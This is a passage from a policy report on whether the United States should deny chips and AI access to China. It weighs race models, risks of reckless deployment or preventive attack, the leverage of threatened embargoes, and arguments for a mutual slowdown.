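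Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI. Under these inputs, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Both can be true only if most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. In the full calibration, where computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, diffusion initially accounts for 81% of that progress.

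So a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause. If the leader uses the pause for safety research, Gan's simulated risk of catastrophe is 29%, compared with 80% when both sides race. (The model assumes that a leader racing alone would face a 75% risk, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the levels.) *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down without a global agreement, since the case for coordinating assumes that China might otherwise overtake it. Gan's result gives some support to slowing down without an agreement, but only for about a year.

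How long the leader can wait also depends on what counts as losing. If the leader waits a full 36 months while the follower races, the follower overtakes it but then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability. The leader restarts and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The leader therefore has far more than a year if only finishing first matters, but not if a rival could do lasting harm with a temporary lead.

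### How much time denial adds

Gan then weakens the follower in several ways and recalculates. In the last column, the leader pauses for as long as it can without being overtaken.

| Change | Catch-up time (months) | Longest pause (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 12.0 | 29% |
| Growth of follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 | 13.4 | 24% |
| Speed of follower's own research cut by 25% | 13.5 | 13.5 | 24% |
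| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 15.2 | 18% |

The two changes to the follower's research represent limits on hardware, and slower diffusion represents better protection of algorithmic secrets. Halving the growth of a country's research capacity would be drastic, yet it gives the leader less than six extra weeks. The follower keeps the capacity it already has, so slower growth takes time to matter, and in the meantime the follower still learns from the leader.

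Relative to the size of the cut, slowing the follower's own research by denying it chips is about as effective as slowing diffusion by protecting secrets. A 25% cut in research speed adds 1.5 months, and a 50% cut in diffusion adds 2.9. In the simple version of the model, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

That balance depends on the assumed lag, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months. With catch-up time held at 12 months, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58%. A 10% cut in the follower's own research then adds 0.4 months in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Nobody has measured the diffusion share directly. Gan also treats diffusion as independent of hardware, but a follower needs chips to train on a rival's outputs or to run a stolen model. If a chip shortage also slows copying,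 the table understates the effect of an embargo.

In this model, even very effective denial only postpones the date when the follower catches up, because the follower's research capacity keeps doubling every year. With diffusion set to zero and everything else left as calibrated, Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about 20 months. Also halving the speed of the follower's own research raises that to about 29 months. A permanent cap on the follower's research capacity would do more, but a cap is much harder to enforce than a delay.

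Whether 20 or 29 months is enough depends on how much time safety needs. It would cover Amodei's extra year or two. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would slow China down only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei and Lifland both accept that denial can give the leader more time. They disagree about how hard the remaining safety problems are, and modeling a race can't resolve that disagreement.

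### Whether the leader spends the time on safety

In Gan's model, extra time alone does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months but uses all its computing power to serve customers, the risk is 71%, compared with 29% if it does safety research.

The risk also depends on when the leader slows down. A rule that holds the leader's monthly risk below a ceiling slows it most near the end, when its systems are most capable. This lowers the leader's own risk but gives the follower time to catch up with equally capable but less carefully developed systems, and total risk rises from 80% to 97%. The risk is much lower, at 41%, if the leader spreads the delay over the whole period by putting 5% of its computing power into making its models more capable and 25% into safety.

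These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the scale, for example because the winner can then protect everyone. If the follower goes on to complete its own programme, the risk is 99% when both race and 94% when the leader pauses for 12 months. Delaying the follower then does little good unless the follower also stops or becomes more careful. The 94% falls to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47% if the follower keeps its slower safety research but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. An embargo that made the follower less willing to adopt the leader's safety methods could therefore do more harm than good.

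A leader with time to spare may not use it for safety. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues it always does, but that model treats the leader as a single team. The United States has several companies competing with each other, and keeping chips from China does not ease that competition. The embargo could even intensify it if more chips are left for American buyers.

Four years of American chip controls have not by themselves led American AI companies to slow down so far. Anthropic credits the controls with helping to defend a substantial lead in computing power. Yet Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that commercial incentives could make the risks worse. American companies might have gone even faster if they had feared China more.

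Amodei's plan reflects this by including outside evaluators inside companies and industry-wide speed limits. The delays proposed so far are short compared with the lead. In November Amodei suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If Anthropic kept to this wait throughout, Lifland expects the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

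All of these delays are well under the 12-month lead that Gan gives the leader before any further denial. If that figure is roughly right, American developers could take every one of these precautions now without losing the lead to China, and the main obstacle is their competition with one another.

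## The view that feared denial makes followers cut corners, hide or attack

Denial may make the follower more dangerous, although the case for it in Amodei's essays treats it mainly as a way to slow the follower down. In the worked example, a follower that put the chance of denial between 0.47 and 0.625 per period rushed, though it would have worked carefully if it had felt safe. On this view, a state that hates losing and thinks its time is running out may well rush too. It may also hide its programme, or attack the leader while it still can.

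### Deploying before the technology is safe

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a follower that cuts corners because it is behind. Two states race to be first to use a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the follower at level 1. Each period then goes as follows:

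1. Each state waits or deploys the technology. If it deploys, it chooses how capable a version to use, up to its own knowledge level.
2. A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version goes first, and the other gets its chance only if that attempt fails harmlessly.
3. If the race is still on, each state has the same chance, α, of moving up a level before the next period.

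A more capable version is more likely to win. The risk of disaster depends on how close a state goes to the limit of its knowledge. If it deploys the most capable version it can build, the risk is δ₀, and holding back by one level lowers the risk to δ₁. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so its deployments cannot fail by themselves or cause a disaster.

The payoffs are those of the worked example, except that losing is worth −e, where e (enmity) can be anything between 0 and 1.

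A follower at level 1 can deploy only the most capable version it knows how to build, at risk δ₀. If it caught up to level 2, it could deploy something equally capable at the lower risk δ₁. Stafford and his co-authors compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat and those far behind give up, but a runner who is somewhat behind can win only by cutting a corner.

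### When a gap is riskier than a tie

Their main result on this point, Proposition 2, depends on the product e(1 − σ₁). Here σ₁ is the chance that a version of capability 1 fails harmlessly, so 1 − σ₁ is the chance that it settles the race, by victory or by disaster. There are three cases:

- If the product is at or below 2δ₁, neither state deploys until someone has mastered the technology, and there is no risk of disaster.
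- If it is between 2δ₁ and a higher threshold, τ, the follower waits. If it catches up, both states deploy cautiously, so a tie is riskier than a gap.
- If it is above τ, the follower deploys from behind, at risk δ₀, and a gap is riskier than a tie.

The proof requires δ₁ to be low, δ₀ to be intermediate, and research to be either slow enough or fast enough. Numerical checks in *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggest that the pattern holds more widely. It also holds with more than two states, or if a disaster hurts only the state that causes it. These are best-case results, because where the model allows several patterns of behaviour, the paper uses the one with the lowest risk.

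A simplified calculation shows why the product matters. Suppose the follower would win with chance w if it waited, so that waiting is worth −(1 − w)e. Leaving aside anything the leader deploys in the meantime, one attempt at deployment changes the follower's expected payoff by

(1 − w)e(1 − σ₁) − δ₀

The first term is the expected loss that the follower escapes if its attempt settles the race, and the second is the expected loss from a disaster. The follower deploys if the total is positive. Two tied states at level 2 each have a w of one half and can use the cautious version. They therefore deploy early only if half of e(1 − σ₁) is more than δ₁, which gives the threshold of 2δ₁.

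The leader sometimes responds to a reckless follower by taking more risk itself, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. That would use up some of the time that Amodei and Aschenbrenner hope to gain for safety.

### Weak denial and strong denial

Neither state in this model can interfere with the other, and both learn at the same rate, so any account of denial is an interpretation of the model rather than a result that Stafford and his co-authors proved. The natural reading is that blocking the follower's research makes a gamble more attractive, because it lowers w, the follower's chance of winning by waiting. On the same reading, taking away the chips the follower needs to run its current systems makes a gamble less attractive, because it lowers 1 − σ₁, the follower's chance of settling the race now.

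In one example, enmity is 0.6 and δ₀ is 11%. If research is slow and nobody deploys early, the follower has an even chance of catching up before the leader masters the technology. If it catches up, it has an even chance of winning, so w starts at 25%.

| Effect of denial | Chance of winning by waiting | If it deploys now: win / disaster | Gain from deploying now | Follower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
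| None | 25% | 11% / 11% | −0.011 | waits |
| Stops its research | 0% | 11% / 11% | +0.022 | deploys |
| Also weakens its current system | 0% | 4% / 11% | −0.020 | waits |

In the second row, denial has removed the follower's future prospects but left it with a technology that might still work. Stafford and his co-authors worry about this capable but frustrated follower. In the third row, the follower is no longer capable enough for the gamble to be worthwhile, and it has in effect conceded.

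The follower waits in that last row only under two assumptions. One is that the embargo doesn't increase enmity. If being cut off made the follower hate losing more, so that e rose from 0.6 to 0.8, it would deploy even its weakened system. The other is that the weakened system is as dangerous as before. If the chance of disaster fell in the same proportion as the chance of winning, deploying would remain worthwhile however weak the system became, because disaster is the only downside of deploying in this model.

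Strong denial also has to last. Stafford and his co-authors expect that a frustrated follower, at first too weak to gamble, will become more reckless as it starts to catch up. If smuggling or domestic chipmaking slowly undid an embargo, the follower would pass back through the dangerous range.

The model also implies that a leader has a stronger case for sharing safety research with a desperate follower than with a relaxed one. In one example, with enmity at only 0.3, the follower stays out while the risk of its best version is between about 17% and 20%. If that risk falls below 17%, both states deploy the most capable version they can at every stage, so a small safety improvement can make the race more dangerous. This is less likely at high enmity, because a state that would deploy anyway does less harm if its technology is safer.

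Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online participants as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but raised the chance that the player would lose everything if they won or tied.

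The experiment supported neither of its two preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Further analysis found that players who were behind made more unsafe choices, but the effect depended on what both players had just done and was only barely significant in one version of the analysis. A rival's unsafe choice in the previous round predicted unsafe choices much more reliably. No player could stop another, so the experiment tested the effect of being behind, not of fearing denial.

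### Hiding is usually slower than sprinting

A follower that fears denial may try to avoid the leader's attention instead of trying to outrun it. In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang sorts states that have pursued nuclear weapons by their strategy. Hedgers develop the ingredients of a bomb but put off the decision to build one. Sprinters, such as the Soviet Union, France and China, build as fast as they can. Sheltered pursuers rely on a great power willing to tolerate and protect their programme, as Pakistan did with the United States in the 1980s. Hiders put secrecy before speed because they expect others to stop them if they are found out. South Africa did this, as did Iraq after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor.

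In Narang's account, the states that sprint are mostly those that don't expect anyone to stop them. Fear of denial leads states to hide their programmes, which slows the work because they have to use smaller or disguised facilities and can't openly buy what they need. This fits poorly with the claim that frightened followers hurry.

The worked example can accommodate both. Suppose the follower can also build carefully in secret, which takes three periods instead of two and costs 0.12 instead of 0.06. If secrecy cuts the chance of denial in each period to a third of h, the gain over conceding is

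0.3(1 − h/3)³ − 0.12

The follower now works openly and carefully while h is below about 0.24, hides from there to about 0.79, and never rushes. If secrecy only halves the chance of denial, hiding is never the follower's best choice, and the follower rushes in the same range as before. Whether fear of denial makes the follower rush or hide therefore depends largely on how well it can hide its programme.

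Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, which currently favours the leader in AI. But a chip shortage gives the follower a strong reason to look for methods that need fewer chips, and those methods would also make a project easier to hide.

The example assumes that a secret programme is as careful as an open one, which may be too optimistic. Staff in a secret programme can't ask outsiders to check their work, and managers who fear discovery have a reason to skip tests that would take longer or involve more people. Secrecy also prevents the leader from knowing whether a follower has given up or is continuing in secret. In the patent-race models in the previous section, the leader could slow down only because it could watch the follower and respond in time.

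### Attacking before the window closes

A follower has reason to hide or rush only while it still hopes to finish its own programme. If it loses that hope, it may try to stop the leader's programme by force.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how this could happen even if the two sides agree about their relative strength and the costs of war. (Fearon's account of optimism, by contrast, starts from a disagreement.) Suppose power is about to shift from one side to the other. The rising side would like to avoid a war now by promising not to exploit its strength later, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise. The declining side knows this. Powell's condition for war is

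βM′ᵣ − Mᵣ > B − (Mᵣ + Mₔ)

B is the total value of everything the two sides have to divide, now and in future. Mᵣ and Mₔ are what the rising and declining sides could each secure by fighting today. M′ᵣ is what the rising side could secure by fighting later, and β discounts it for the delay. The left side of the inequality is how much the rising side's position will improve. The right side is how much of the total fighting would destroy.

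A follower with a closing window is the declining side here, however fast its economy is growing. Suppose the two sides are dividing a total of 100. If the follower attacked now, it could secure 30 and the leader 50, and the war would destroy the other 20. Once the leader has finished its AI or completed its embargo, the leader could secure 85, after allowing for the delay. That gain of 35 is more than the 20 that peace saves, so the follower attacks. Peace could give the follower at most 15, because the leader could always take the other 85 by force. If the leader could later secure only 65, peace could give the follower up to 35, and the two sides could reach a deal.

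The obstacle in *War as a Commitment Problem* is the leader's future strength, whereas Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) focuses on the follower's future supplies. His theory of trade expectations holds that depending on another country for vital goods makes a state more peaceful if it expects the trade to continue, and more inclined to fight if it expects to be cut off. His cases include Japan's decision to go to war in 1941.

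Suppose imported chips are worth 10 to a country while it can buy them, but losing them after building an industry around them would be worth −20. If the country sees a 90% chance that the trade will continue, the trade's expected value is 7. At 50% it is −5, even if the country is receiving just as many chips as before. On this theory, a follower that can buy all the chips it wants but expects an embargo next year may be more dangerous than one already under an embargo that it expects to end. The leader also has an easier remedy in Copeland's account than in Powell's. It can make future sales more predictable without giving up its lead, whereas a promise not to use overwhelming power is very hard to make believable.

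In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine that second kind of promise, made to a government that fears the United States would use powerful AI to end its existence as an independent state. If the United States secretly intended to do this, it could make every reassuring gesture, wait until it had the AI, and then break its word. Only a penalty larger than the gains from domination would deter it, and today's penalties, such as damage to its reputation, might look trivial by then. Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise is difficult to make if US dominance is certain, but more feasible if the rival is unsure what the United States can or will do.

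### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, assessed when a state might use force over AGI. The version of their study that the research organisation RAND published identifies four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes:

- the kind of power shift that the state expects
- how well an attack would work
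- what the attack would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway

The risk of war is highest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets there first will stay ahead. To start a war, leaders would have to believe that the shift in power would be irreversible and leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without setting off a general war just as bad. These conditions are hard to meet all at once, and Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

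They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting a monopoly. An attack to preserve a monopoly would come from a leader that already has AGI, and would be the extreme form of what this report calls denial, used against the follower. Their analysis therefore gives the follower some reason to fear denial, but suggests that a desperate first strike by the follower is less likely than an attack by the leader.

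Other researchers think preventive conflict is more likely, and Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of the range. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing implies a risk of preventive conflict. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then the United States has a reason to race and its rivals have a reason to stop it by force. Anyone who finds it far-fetched that rivals would use force should also doubt some of the reasons for racing.

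The main restraint on an attack is the losses it would cause. In the example for Powell's inequality, suppose the leader has nuclear weapons, and a war now would leave the follower with 5 and the leader with 10. Peace then saves 85. The leader's position still improves by 75, but that is no longer enough to make the follower fight, because the follower could get 15 from peace and only 5 from war. Sabotage causes far smaller losses than war, and the view that each side can stop the other relies on sabotage.

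Patell and Guest point out that a follower may also be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the United States would use it to destroy its rivals. If the follower gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put the chance of all three at about 12%. It might also expect to catch up later, in which case it would need reassurance only until then.

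There are good reasons for such doubts. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a country can protect its nuclear command systems from cyberattack by keeping them off outside networks. Even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole arsenal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Fearon makes a similar argument about countermeasures, but they add that unjustified fears could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. They also suggest that a weaker state losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. That would be a dangerous way of cutting corners even if the follower never intended to attack.

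Supporters of strong denial can reply that a follower that is far enough behind has no reason to gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* supports this reply, because overall risk in its model is often lowest when the follower has little chance of winning even by cutting corners. But the model doesn't let the follower attack, and in Powell's inequality a large gap makes an attack more likely. The further ahead the leader expects to get, the more its position will improve and the less the follower can hope for from peace. The follower can still use missiles and saboteurs even if its AI is weak. Denial strong enough to rule out a reckless AI programme could therefore give the follower a stronger motive to attack, held back mainly by the cost of war and its doubts about what AI can do.

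## The view that denial works best when held in reserve

According to Copeland, a follower whose supplies look secure has less reason to attack and more to lose by provoking its supplier. On this view, if the leader stops selling chips, the follower builds substitutes, and the leader can then no longer use the threat of an embargo as leverage.

The best-known advocate of continued sales is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. In May 2025, Huang argued that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster (Semafor, *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’*, 2025). That October he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025). He predicted that Chinese engineers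 would now build their own complete set of chips and software and export it, as Huawei had done with 5G phone networks (CSIS, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025). He repeated the core of the argument to Congress in December 2026, while accepting that national security requires some limits on sales. Nvidia has a lot of money at stake, since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

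In July 2025, when Washington let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, to China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build". Quartz quoted him as saying the aim was for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wanted to sell China older chips to take market share from Huawei, according to *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025).

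Market share and leverage are different aims, though. Huang mostly argues for market share, and Nvidia gains from outselling Huawei even if Washington never threatens anyone. The sales give the United States leverage only if it might stop them and China would change its behaviour to prevent that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to describing leverage when he called the H20 ban "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. After the London talks, the United States agreed to lift some export controls and China agreed to ease its own restrictions on rare earths, although Bessent had earlier denied a quid pro quo.

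But the H20 ban was already in force, so it was not a threat held in reserve. A leader can also offer to lift an embargo in exchange for concessions, as long as the follower has no good substitute and expects the renewed sales to last. The leader loses this leverage once the follower has a good substitute, and an embargo contributes to that only by giving the follower a reason to build one.

### Chokepoints and threats

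Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains where such leverage comes from. Many economic networks have hubs that most traffic has to pass through, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) summarises these as the chokepoint effect, which is the power to deny access, and the panopticon effect, which is the power to gather information. The state loses both powers if the target finds another route.

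The panopticon effect gives the leader another reason to keep selling. A leader that sells chips or rents computing power to a follower has some idea of how large the follower's programme is. A follower that makes its own chips is harder to watch, which matters if the leader wants to slow down without being overtaken in secret.

A large market share doesn't prove leverage. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) recalls an old idea that a country's dependence is determined by how well it could find substitutes if trade stopped, and notes that most research has used trade flows as a proxy. Nvidia's former 95% share shows that Chinese buyers preferred its chips, but not how badly they would have done without them.

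The usual evidence that threats can outperform sanctions comes from the political scientist Daniel Drezner. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), he found that many American attempts at economic coercion ended at the threat stage, and that these won larger concessions than the attempts that went on to sanctions. This is partly a selection effect, because targets that are willing to give in have every reason to do so before sanctions start, which leaves mostly stubborn targets under sanctions. The finding therefore doesn't show that a stubborn follower would have conceded more if the leader had stopped at threats.

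Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), is less encouraging for the AI case. It argues that states threaten adversaries more readily than allies, but that adversaries concede less because they expect more conflicts and fear that a concession now will weaken them in the next one. China would probably see American demands about AI this way.

### When a follower pays for a substitute

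A follower should invest in a domestic substitute for imported chips if the expected loss the substitute would prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower's AI programme is worth 100 with imported chips. If the leader stops selling them, the programme is worth 20 without a substitute and 60 with one. The substitute costs 12 to develop and saves 40 if sales stop, so it is worth building if the follower thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 12/40, or 30%.

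When the follower puts the chance of an embargo at 10%, the expected saving from building is only 4, so it keeps relying on imports. The leader could then threaten it with a loss of 80. If an official hints at a future embargo and the follower's estimate rises to 35%, the expected saving becomes 14 and the follower builds. The loss the leader can threaten then falls from 80 to 40, even though it has not withheld any chips.

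An actual embargo would raise the estimate further, and it might also make the substitute cheaper by giving domestic chipmakers the whole home market. If the cost fell from 12 to 4, the follower would build at any estimate above 10%. Huang's and Sacks's concern about market share is therefore relevant to leverage. However, the follower's government can create the same home market by ordering its companies to buy domestic chips.

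A follower that thinks a cut-off is very unlikely won't build substitutes, but it won't fear the threat either. The leader can solve this by making the threat conditional. Suppose the follower expects a 5% chance of a cut-off if it keeps an agreement and a 90% chance if it breaks it. A follower that intends to comply would save only 2 by building substitutes, so it doesn't build them. Breaking the agreement would raise its expected loss from 4 to 72. For this to work, the leader must convince the follower that continued sales depend on the follower's own conduct. That is hard if the leader also changes its export rules to win trade concessions or because a new administration disagrees with the last one.

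The leader can harm the follower by using a threat to make demands, even if it never carries the threat out. Suppose the follower is certain that the leader will demand as much as it can. Without a substitute, the follower would concede up to 80. With one, it would concede at most 40 and spend 12 on building, so it builds. If the leader could commit to demanding no more than 50, the follower would concede 50 and not build. The leader would get 50 instead of 40, and the follower would lose 50 instead of 52.

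Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, derive this kind of result in a full model of international trade. In their basic version, about payment systems, every country cuts itself off from the dominant supplier because it expects coercion. The supplier gains power by committing to limit that coercion. A leader in AI would likewise have to restrict its own freedom to threaten denial, as well as keep denial in reserve.

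They also find that leverage falls quickly once an alternative exists. A supplier that controls 95% of an input has much more power than one that controls 85%, because the extra 10% available elsewhere can be enough to keep a medium-sized economy going. A follower as large as China would need more than that, but it would not have to match Nvidia before American threats lost much of their force.

*Foreign Political Risk and Technological Change* (Flynn, Levy and colleagues, 2025) provides the best statistical evidence that risk alone prompts substitution. When political risk rose in the countries that supplied an American industry, patenting in that industry increased in the following years. In a global sample, the response was much stronger when the risk came from countries that were not allies, and the response came largely from countries that already innovated heavily. China meets both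 conditions as a buyer of American chips. The paper's measure of risk covers many kinds of political trouble, such as internal conflict and expropriation, so it does not isolate the effect of a threatened embargo.

### Satellite navigation and centrifuges

Satellite navigation is a fairly close precedent for dependence on a supplier that rarely uses its power. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) and lets everyone use it for free, but it used to deliberately make the civilian signal less accurate. President Clinton ended this in May 2000. In 2007 the United States made about as clear a promise of restraint as a supplier can make, announcing that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the signal this way.

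Holding denial in reserve didn't stop others from building alternatives to GPS. The European Union approved Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, in 2002 over American objections, although most of its members were American allies. China had started work on BeiDou in 1994. According to a widely repeated Chinese account, the military lost track of missiles during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis and suspected American interference with GPS, which made an independent system more urgent. Europe and China both kept using GPS while they built their own systems. Even a small chance of losing navigation in a war apparently justified the expense.

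But the substitutes for GPS took a long time to build. Galileo began offering services in 2016, and BeiDou completed its global network in 2020. If a follower took that long to replace the leader's chips, the leader would keep its leverage through any AI race that ends within the next decade. Holding denial in reserve may therefore be reasonable in a short race, even if it always fails eventually, though a short race is also when each chip sold helps the follower most.

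Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, are an example of a technology that suppliers did withhold. The United States and its partners began keeping centrifuge designs secret around 1960, and supplier states later restricted exports of parts. R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) concluded from the history of centrifuge programmes that many states, including developing ones, could build basic machines without foreign help. Supply controls could slow a programme, but Kemp thought that preventing proliferation would depend increasingly on whether states wanted the bomb.

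Kemp's cases support the claim that denial leads to self-reliance, but they don't show that continued sales would have kept those states dependent. A state that wanted a secret bomb might have built its own centrifuges anyway. Chips are also much harder to copy than centrifuges. A basic centrifuge needs only mid-twentieth-century engineering, whereas the most advanced chips require lithography machines made by only one company, ASML in the Netherlands.

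This suggests that the policy would be more coherent if the leader sold chips but withheld the machines for making them. In the example, a substitute that cost more than 40 would never be worth building, however likely a cut-off seemed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. But withholding the machines is itself a strong sign that the chips may be next.

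### What the sales give the follower

Critics of chip sales say the follower gets stronger immediately, while the leverage may never be used. Democratic senator Slotkin (2025) wrote to Lutnick that every chip sent to China narrows the gap between the two countries' militaries. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that looser US rules could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

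The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Huang on this in *Jensen Huang* in April 2026. Patel argued that any additional computing power helps China train better models and run more copies of them, and that the next few years are critical because such models can find and exploit software flaws. Huang replied that China already has enough chips for this and plenty of cheap electricity to make up for their lower quality.

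Huang's reply weakens the case for leverage. If China can manage without Nvidia, the threat to stop selling is weak. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) took the opposite position, that Chinese companies can't match the scale of Nvidia's production. If the committee is right, the threat is serious, but each sale also gives China chips it couldn't otherwise get, so the chips that provide the most leverage are also the ones that most help the follower's programme.

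Chips are also poorly suited to this purpose, because those already delivered keep working after an embargo. Access to a rented data centre or an AI model is much easier to withdraw. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly separate out foreign users, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that even allies now have to plan for losing access, though few could afford to build comparable models.

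### Credibility and expected denial

A threat that the leader never carries out may also stop being believable, especially if the leader profits from the sales. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) notes that when President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to China, he attached a 25% fee. A government that collects a quarter of the revenue has a reason to keep allowing the sales whatever China does. It could restore credibility with an occasional short embargo, but that would give the follower more reason to build substitutes.

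The objection that best fits China is that China expects denial anyway, and will buy American chips while it develops its own. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that hopes of keeping China dependent on American technology conflict with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Patel pointed out to Huang that years of Tesla and iPhone sales had not stopped Chinese companies from making competitive cars and phones. Huang answered that computing is different, because developers write software for a particular kind of chip and find it hard to switch. That is plausible for individual developers, but a government worried about an embargo can make its companies switch anyway.

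Lutnick's remark about addiction, made while explaining a plan to keep China dependent, seems to have given China another reason to reduce that dependence. Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese leaders found the remark insulting and that it intensified the effort to move away from foreign chips.

The United States has restricted chip sales, allowed them and restricted them again so often that a promise of steady supply would be hard to believe. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that new American rules in November 2026 deepened China's chip shortage while China pushed harder for self-reliance. The case for holding denial in reserve was probably stronger before the first controls in 2022, when a Chinese company deciding whether to fund a domestic alternative could still reasonably expect to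 keep buying from Nvidia.

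## The view that agreement needs a follower that cannot be stopped

As China replaces American chips, the United States loses the power to stop China's AI programme by withholding them. Those who want to keep that power in reserve see this as a loss. Others think it makes a serious agreement more likely, because a leader that can stop its rival has little reason to accept limits on itself.

### When a race is not worth running

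In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model about as good at reasoning as recent American ones, and many Americans called for the United States to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, doubted that China had caught up, but argued that if it had, both countries should race less.

They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run. Two runners who start level should call the race off if they can. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

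1. If winning brings lasting dominance, losing brings domination by the other country, or even destruction.
2. A country that is far ahead will probably win, so racing may be worthwhile. Near parity, each country has a real chance of losing, which makes racing less valuable and much more of a gamble.
3. Countries that are averse to this risk should prefer to cancel the race. They would give up the chance of dominance but keep most of the economic growth and medical progress.
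4. If both then get transformative AI at about the same time, the balance of power stays roughly as it is. Neither has a brief advantage that it is tempted to use before the other catches up, and neither has a reason to attack first because it expects the other to gain one.

Some invented figures show how close the race has to be. Suppose each country values dominance at 1, being dominated at −2, and cancelling at 0. A country with chance p of winning expects p − 2(1 − p) from racing, which is above zero only if p is more than two-thirds. Both countries therefore want to cancel as long as neither is more than two-thirds likely to win. If being dominated is valued at −10 instead, both want to cancel unless one is more than about 91% likely to win. Unequal sides can therefore both want to cancel, provided the leader takes the possibility of defeat seriously.

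Denial matters here because it makes the leader more confident. A leader that is only slightly ahead but sure it can block the follower has as little reason to cancel as one that is years ahead.

A deal may still be possible in a lopsided race. If winning is worth 1, losing is worth −2, and the leader is 90% likely to win, racing is worth 0.7 to the leader and −1.7 to the follower, so the follower could in principle compensate the leader for stopping. Goldstein and Salib's argument is about an even truce, in which neither side compensates the other.

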